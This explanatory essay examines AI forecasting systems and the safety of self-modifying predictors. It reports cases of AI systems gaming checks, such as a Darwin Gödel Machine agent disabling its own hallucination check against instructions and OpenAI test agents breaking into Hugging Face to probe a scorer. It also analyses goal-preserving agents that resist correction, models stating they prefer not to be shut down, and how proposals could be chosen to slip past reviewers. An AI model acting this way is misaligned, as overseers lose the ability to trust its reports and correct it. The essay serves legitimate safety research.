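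The human results in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with human forecasters.

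Another problem is that an AI shown a prediction market's current price can repeat it and match the crowd without any skill of its own, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out. An earlier model's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the prices they had received. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close.

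In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one developer had built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months. Still, the results are good evidence that a predictor doesn't need to take over computers or run its own experiments to match good human forecasters on short-term questions. They are weaker evidence about questions that nobody has studied, because the systems depend heavily on information that people have already collected, including human forecasts.

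### Whether forecasters try to influence outcomes

No published study appears to have tested whether these forecasters try to influence the events they predict, so their good tournament results aren't evidence either way.

The question matters more now that more people act on AI forecasts. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic co-founder Toby Shevlane says AI forecasting is probably already having a small effect on financial markets, because some customers trade using Mantic's forecasts. FutureSearch also bets on its AI's forecasts in a prediction market. Shevlane adds that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions. A system graded on its answers to those questions could raise its score by asking easy ones.

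Present systems may not be good at exploiting such openings. To steer an event deliberately, a forecaster has to estimate what will happen if it gives one forecast instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the AI systems the Forecasting Research Institute tested about a year earlier did much worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Experts expect gradual improvement. The institute is also using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI systems can forecast the effects of a single change, because researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. Researchers could test for steering in the same way, by showing a forecast to the players in one copy of a game, hiding it in another, and checking whether training makes the forecaster prefer predictions that change the result in its favour.

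Economists have long used a simpler setting in which forecasts determine the outcome. *Machine Spirits* (2026) repeats one of their experiments with language models in place of people. Six models forecast a price over 50 periods, their forecasts set the actual price, and each model's earnings depend on its forecast and that price. This comes close to the right conditions for a test of steering, but a price bubble wouldn't be enough to show it, because a model that only predicts the price should also forecast a high one when the other five are likely to.

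### Instrumental behaviour and reinforcement learning

No one has tested forecasters directly, so the next best evidence comes from studying whether reinforcement learning makes language models more inclined to pursue instrumental goals in general. Hubinger describes an earlier study by Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in which language models said they would prefer not to be shut down and would give up short-term gains for long-term ones. Stating such preferences in answer to a question is much weaker evidence than acting on them.

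In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He, Li and colleagues asked whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They built a benchmark of 76 tasks in six categories, including avoiding shutdown, hacking computers and hiding unwanted behaviour. In one task, they told the model to run a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and asked it about any steps that people might not immediately notice.

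In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to test 16 versions of a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved over the course of its training. Another language model judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning. OLMo's developers had trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

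| Stage of training | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Someone who compared only the first and last rows might conclude that training steadily reduced the behaviour, while someone who tested at step 200 might conclude the opposite. Between the first and last versions, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started to. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5 per cent before reinforcement learning to 22.4 per cent at the end. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct maths or code gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or protect itself. The same would apply to many scores for predictive accuracy,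 as long as the model can't affect the outcomes it predicts.

The result counts against the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more instrumental behaviour, but it comes from one family of models and the judging was uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average, and only 55 per cent at the peak. The experiment also limited the length of answers, so if the later versions reasoned for longer, some may have reached the limit before proposing anything. The benchmark grades what a model writes about a story, not what it does with real tools.

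In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The incident shows that capable systems with tools can pursue a score through computers they were never meant to touch, which makes Omohundro's argument harder to dismiss as applied to planners. These agents were built to solve tasks, not to make predictions. The incident is weak evidence about a forecaster that only reads web pages and states a probability, but it would be much more relevant to a forecaster that developers built by giving this kind of agent an accuracy score.

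### Language models as self-predictors

That distinction between predictors and agents would partly disappear if all language models were predictors that act. The 2026 proposal discussed earlier with the dark-room problem interprets them this way. On this view, a language model has no separate goal or reward and predicts the text that best fits its picture of the situation, including itself.

The proposal defines an action as a belief that, like a self-fulfilling forecast, becomes more likely to be true when the system holds it. If you believe that you are about to pick up a glass of water, you probably will. A goal is then an outcome that the system expects and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty. But the definition doesn't yet cover long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. A plan to improve forecasts over twenty years could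 easily be such a goal.

The proposal's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that sometimes recognises an ethical test as artificial and behaves badly anyway. It does so more often when it takes the test for a puzzle or a game than when it suspects a trap. The proposed explanation is that the model continues the story in whatever way makes most sense. That is plausible, but a model trained to do what its users seem to want would also behave differently in a game and in a trap. The example therefore illustrates the explanation but doesn't rule out this alternative. Testing between them would require a situation where the most predictable continuation differs from the most rewarding one.

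A related claim is that models can anticipate their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested this by comparing models' behaviour in nine evaluations with their own predictions of it. The correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The models seemed to rely on a general theory of AI assistants rather than special knowledge of themselves.

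Training can improve these predictions. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained several models to predict properties of their own answers and tested them on new sets of questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behavior, and both improved substantially. The paper notes that no such training is known to carry over to an entirely new setting.

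Poor self-reports make it harder to assume that today's language models have the detailed self-knowledge the proposal predicts, but they don't refute the proposal. A network might use a model of itself to choose its next word and still be unable to describe that model when asked. *Strangers to Themselves* also found that training a model on records of its own behaviour changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

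## Whether an outside decision procedure can stay in charge of a self-modifying predictor

When engineers train a model on records of its own behaviour, they choose when to train it and whether to keep the result. A predictor that rewrites its own code takes over some of those choices. How much control people keep depends on which code the predictor can rewrite and who decides whether the new version runs.

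If the city's rain forecaster learned to program well enough to improve itself, the engineers could let it propose changes and install only those that they or a separate program of theirs accept. They could also let it rewrite itself freely, as long as each new version passes an accuracy test on past weather before anyone uses its forecasts. Or they could let it rewrite everything on its computer, including the test.

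| What the forecaster may do | What the engineers still control | What they no longer control |
|---|---|---|
| Propose changes for approval | Which changes take effect | Which changes they get to consider |
| Rewrite itself, subject to an accuracy test | The score a new version must reach | Everything the test doesn't measure |
| Rewrite itself and the test | Whatever the forecaster can't reach, such as the power supply | Whether a pass means anything |

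The right to reject changes helps the engineers only if they can recognise harmful ones. Suppose they catch 95 per cent of harmful changes, and the forecaster sends them 200 proposals a year, of which one in a hundred is harmful by accident. About one harmful change will get through every ten years. But a forecaster that planned to get a particular harmful change installed could write fifty versions of it, predict how the engineers would react to each, and submit the one they were most likely to miss. The engineers can infer almost nothing about such proposals from their 95 per cent success rate. Even with a veto over every change, they need to know whether the forecaster chooses proposals for the effect on the people reviewing them.

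An accuracy test is easier for the engineers because they don't have to understand the new code, but it lets them control only the score. A new version could still pass if it started contacting other computers or relied on a weather station that is about to close.

Once the forecaster can edit the test, the engineers can't rely on the result. The forecaster could spoil the test without having a motive to do so. For example, a routine that deletes slow code might delete the test because it takes an hour to run. The engineers could still cut the power or restore an old copy if they noticed the problem and the forecaster couldn't reach the switch or the copies.

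### What a test on past data cannot detect

An accuracy test on past nights has the same limitation as training on them. Two versions that make the same predictions for every recorded night get the same score, however much they differ in other cases, so the steering predictor from the dispute about training would pass the test.

The same thing can happen without any steering. Suppose the sea never got warmer than 24 degrees in the twenty years on record. For a night when it reaches 26 degrees, the old version would forecast a 0.9 chance of rain and the new one 0.2. If 0.9 is right, the new version's expected loss on such nights is 0.58 instead of 0.09, but the test can't detect this because the record includes no such nights.

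A longer record helps reveal faults that occur at random. A fault that occurs on one night in a thousand will almost certainly appear in 7,300 nights. But if a fault occurs only above 25 degrees and every recorded night was cooler, another twenty cool years won't reveal it.

Frequent self-modification makes this worse. A forecaster that rewrites itself every week will produce about 100 versions in two years. If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault that can't be detected from the record, the chance of at least one such fault is 63 per cent. Engineers who retrain the forecaster every winter take the same risk only twice in that time, and they have months between retrainings to notice a problem.

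The engineers can improve the test by simulating warm seas, or by running the new version privately alongside the old one for a season. They can also feed both versions thousands of invented readings and look for large disagreements, which doesn't require knowing any outcomes. A disagreement wouldn't show which version was right, but the engineers would know where to look. All these methods work only if someone thinks of the relevant situation or it happens to occur during the trial. A private trial also can't show what happens when people act on the forecasts.

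### A loop that carries out the answers

Tallinn thought that human approval could disappear very easily. In his emails with Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he sorted oracles by whether they could predict the effects of changes to their own code and hardware. An oracle that couldn't do this better than its developers wouldn't really be more powerful than they were. One that could, and made the changes, would keep improving itself. A third kind could improve itself but didn't, because of a protective mechanism or a lack of drive.

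Tallinn considered that last arrangement unstable, because anyone could connect the oracle to what he called a "master" program, a loop that queries the oracle for an action, carries it out and repeats. The loop might request improvements to the oracle's own code and install each one. Or it might have some other measurable goal. In Tallinn's example, it repeatedly queries the oracle for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

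Karnofsky's pseudocode ends by displaying the best action, so a programmer would only have to replace that step with one that carries out the action. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably easy, though he noted that a program that could only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. He doubted that people would want to make the change. Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect it to the controls, and he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do that. He later added that people give software the means to act only when they are very confident that it is safe. Driverless taxis are consistent with that claim, but they also show that people do give software control once they trust it.

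Tallinn then asked whether developers who didn't worry about safety would start by having the tool improve its own code. Karnofsky thought they probably wouldn't, because a tool might be able to cure every disease and still not know how to make itself better at prediction in general. The human method of prediction came from millions of years of trial and error in the real world, which the tool couldn't repeat. If it was clever enough to improve on that method anyway, it could probably already do whatever its owner wanted, so the owner would ask for that directly.

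Karnofsky imagined an unscrupulous owner who wanted to take over the world. This owner would be confident of at least a week's lead over any rival and would see no need to use that time to rewrite code. If the tool's first plan wasn't good enough, the owner might have the tool modify the prediction function and calculate a new plan, repeating this until the plan was fast and reliable enough to display. Above all, the owner would not want a system that changed itself beyond recognition and then acted on its own. Karnofsky expected more responsible developers to ask the tool for possible improvements and consider them, which amounts to letting it propose changes for approval.

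Tallinn answered that evolution had left plenty of room for improvement, because it produced human reasoning recently, from unsuitable materials, and selected for the survival of genes rather than for good thinking. He also thought that a tool as capable as people would obviously think of reprogramming itself, and that it could cause the same trouble by writing another AI. Software teams are always short of good programmers, so he expected developers to use the tool on its own code. Competing groups would also want to reduce the time it spent waiting for people.

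Karnofsky's argument works best for an owner with one big task. A company that sells forecasts every day gains from each small improvement for as long as it stays in business, and it faces the competitive pressure that Gwern describes. So Karnofsky gives a good reason to think a tool can be useful without improving itself, but a weaker reason to expect that people won't have it improve itself anyway.

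### Operators who always take the top-rated action

If the flood office always does whatever the tool rates highest, the office serves as the loop in place of a program. Critics can therefore object that the tool and its operators together form a maximiser, and that it hardly matters whether the tool has a goal of its own.

This correctly describes how the whole system behaves. In the earlier example, the tool gave "close at ten" the top score of 86. An office that always picks the tool's top-scoring option will act just like an automatic controller built to maximise that score. Bengio and colleagues accept this about their own design, noting that a larger system may be agentic even if the predictor inside it isn't.

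The usual reply is that nothing selects the predictor's outputs for their effects. The tool reports 86 because its calculation gives 86, and would do so even if the office were certain to ignore it. A tool that preferred to have the barrier closed at six, a plan with a true score of 69.2, would have to give that plan a false score above 86 to make an obedient office choose it. A tool with no preference has no reason to do this. The goal is also in the office's scoring rule, where people can change it without the predictor trying to stop them.

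The reply answers the worry about dishonest estimates, but an obedient office can still go wrong with honest ones. Suppose it considers 1,000 useless plans, each worth 50, and one good plan worth 75, and the tool's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate among the useless plans will be about 82, so the office will usually pick a useless plan. This happens without any deception, because always taking the top-rated plan favors the plans whose value is most overestimated.

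The scoring rule can also give the whole arrangement subgoals that the predictor lacks. If auditors ask to switch the tool off for a week during the storm season, an honest tool may predict more flooding while it is off. An office that only wants the highest score will then refuse, keeping the tool on even though the tool itself has no goal of staying on.

The objection is strongest when the operators' score is accuracy itself. Suppose the forecaster's engineers ask it for its expected loss after each step they could take, and always take the step with the lowest figure. For the question about the harbour barrier, an honest forecaster will report 0.09 for reading the upstream gauge and 0.0099 for shutting the barrier, so the engineers will shut the barrier. The engineers and a forecaster with no goals together behave like the accuracy-seeking planner in Omohundro's argument. The same is true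 of code changes if the engineers automatically install whichever change has the lowest predicted loss.

An engineer who reads the list can cross out the barrier, but a loop won't. So an outside procedure needs standards besides the predictor's rating, and its operators must sometimes refuse the top-rated option. The reply also fails if developers keep whichever version of the tool gave advice with the best results, because they are then selecting its outputs for their effects, which consequence-invariant training forbids.

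### Which agents preserve their goals

A predictor that can rewrite its own test may have no effective outside check. What it becomes then depends on how it evaluates changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues studied this mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their agents have a utility function, which grades what happens, and a policy, which specifies an action for every possible history. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because one fixed policy can specify how to respond to new experience.

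The agents add up utility over all future steps, giving later steps less weight. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that evaluate the future differently.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to grade the future | Policy it expects to follow later | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Changes its utility function so that everything gets top marks |
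| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent to changing itself, so it may do itself damage |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | Keeps pursuing its original goal and resists correction |

Suppose the rain forecaster's utility each night is 1 minus its Brier loss. With the buoy, that averages 0.91. If each night counts 1 per cent less than the night before, the total is 0.91/(1 − 0.99) = 91. The forecaster could replace its utility function with one that gives 1 every night whatever happens, for a total of 100. It would then have no reason to forecast well and might forecast 0.5 every night, which would total only about 75 under the original utility function.

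A hedonistic forecaster calculates 100 with the change and 91 without it, so it makes the change. A realistic one leaves itself as it is because it calculates only 75 with the change. An ignorant one assumes that its present policy will keep making the forecasts, so it calculates 91 either way and may make the change by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function, at least in the situations it actually meets. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* reached a similar conclusion earlier for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. The newer proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

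A realistic agent that aims at accuracy would therefore speed up its slow code but refuse to redefine accuracy. This would please its engineers if they had given it exactly the right goal, but it would be a serious obstacle if they had made a mistake. Suppose they noticed that the forecaster was shutting the harbour barrier and wanted to add a penalty for doing so. By the forecaster's present standard, the penalty would raise its loss by 0.08 on every such night, so it would have a reason to stop them. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may also stop itself from exploring, since exploration usually lowers its expected utility. If the designers want it to keep learning what its goal should be, it has a reason to make itself stop learning this.

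Preserving a goal doesn't prevent cheating either. The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the evidence the function evaluates, so an accuracy-seeking agent could keep its goal and still use Ring and Orseau's delusion box to alter that evidence.

The forecaster might interfere with the engineers' accuracy test. Suppose it designs a version that predicts past nights slightly less accurately but would do better in a warming climate. The test rejects this version, so a realistic forecaster has a reason to disable the test. It might be right about the weather, but the engineers would also lose their check on every later version.

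The proofs are about ideal agents that plan perfectly and know exactly what each modification will do. We can learn little from them about a predictor that just runs a calculation, because it has no utility function to preserve. It won't resist the engineers' control of the test, but it needs the test more than a realistic agent does, because it won't protect its own accuracy from a bad rewrite.

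### The Scaffold and the Guardrail

The Scientist AI design keeps these choices away from the predictor, which has no memory from one question to the next.

Two other components determine what leaves the system. The Scaffold is code that people can inspect. It calls the predictor and other tools, and decides whether to release an answer, check it first or withhold it. The Guardrail is a predictor that estimates how likely a proposed answer or action is to cause a harm the designers have specified, and rejects the proposal if the risk is too high.

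The harm threshold limits how much answering may raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds), compared with abstaining. Suppose the designers set the threshold at 0.5. If answering raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the log-odds rise by 0.69, and the Scaffold withholds the answer. If answering raises the chance from 30 to 40 per cent, the log-odds rise by only 0.44, so the Scaffold gives the answer, even though this adds a hundred times as much risk. Because the threshold allows much larger increases in risk when harm is already fairly likely than when it is rare, designers would probably want an extra rule for likely harms.

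Small increases can also add up. An answer that multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5 has a difference of 0.41 and passes. Ten such answers in a row could multiply the odds by about 58. Bengio and colleagues use a separate threshold to judge the deployed system as a whole.

When the Scaffold abstains, it outputs a symbol meaning "no prediction", which can trigger a safe fallback. But abstaining isn't always harmless. For example, if a flood office closes its barrier whenever the nightly forecast doesn't arrive, abstaining strands the ships outside. When abstaining is dangerous, a dangerous answer may look acceptable by comparison, so the designers have to make sure the fallback is actually safe.

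The Scaffold also chooses between fixed points. For the bank with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, it could choose 0.1 because that leaves the bank safest. If no fixed point exists, it can release the forecast that comes closest to being one. In the Covid-19 example, where officials impose distancing only if the forecast is above one half, that forecast is 0.5. Officials then don't impose distancing and many cases are certain, so the forecast is wrong by 0.5, and abstaining would probably be more useful.

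When the Scaffold chooses 0.1 for the bank, it selects an answer for its effect on depositors. So in this design the system selects some of its released answers for their effects, though nobody selects the predictor's estimates that way. Bengio and colleagues allow this because the Scaffold must use explicit criteria that people have audited. People can find faults in these criteria by reading them, which is much harder with a preference hidden inside a neural network.

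Self-modification weakens this arrangement. If the system proposes a patch to its own predictor, the current predictor has to assess the patch, and it may predict its successor's behavior poorly. The bound on dangerous predictors also holds only if the training process meets the paper's conditions, so somebody has to check them again if an accepted patch changes that process.

Bengio and colleagues' safety claim doesn't cover agents that use their predictor as a component, or inputs designed to manipulate it. They also acknowledge that a predictor might contain beliefs it can't express in its statements, but they argue that a dangerous use of such beliefs would show up as a pattern of errors. They leave it to people to specify the harm, and write that a definition of harm that held up against a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

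### A system that rewrote its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are infeasible for nearly all practical changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system that replaces the proof with a test.

The procedure starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The procedure then tests the modified agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The agents change only the tools and instructions around the language model,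 not the model itself.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write all the changes instead, progress soon tapered off, so the agents' improvements to themselves helped them make further ones. When both ran on a newer language model, the best agent from SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of tasks and the original agent solved 19 per cent.

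In 2011, Karnofsky asked how anyone could tell a program which changes to its code were improvements without first working out what general intelligence consists of. Zhang and colleagues needed only a set of programming tasks to judge changes, because an agent that programs better should also be better at reprogramming itself. That reasoning doesn't fully carry over to a predictor, since a version that forecasts rain more accurately isn't necessarily better at rewriting its own code.

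Nobody approved the individual changes. The agents could rewrite themselves freely, but they ran in isolated environments with time limits, and they couldn't modify the procedure that managed the archive and chose which agents to develop. The researchers monitored the changes and found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour.

They did find that an agent could game a measure. In a separate experiment, they tried to stop the language model from claiming to have used tools it hadn't used. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this fault. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, without fixing the fault. It had disabled the check by changing its own code, despite an instruction to leave that part alone. A procedure that kept only the top scorer would have chosen this agent over the one that made real progress.

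The agents could not see the scoring code, and Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more common when agents could see it. But the score depended on records that the agents' own code produced, so an agent could spoil the test without touching the scoring code. For the rain forecaster, the engineers would have to protect the test program, the rain gauge and the file of outcomes. If the forecaster could write to that file, it could change the test result almost as easily as by rewriting the test.

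AI companies also use their own systems in their work. Anthropic, for example, has said that its model Claude writes much of the company's code.

Researchers have also let agents modify more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one agent that changes its own tools during a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Being able to edit that procedure is different from being able to edit the test that determines which modifications are kept. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a component that the system can't modify and that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. The evidence this component relies on would also have to be protected from changes by the rest of the system.
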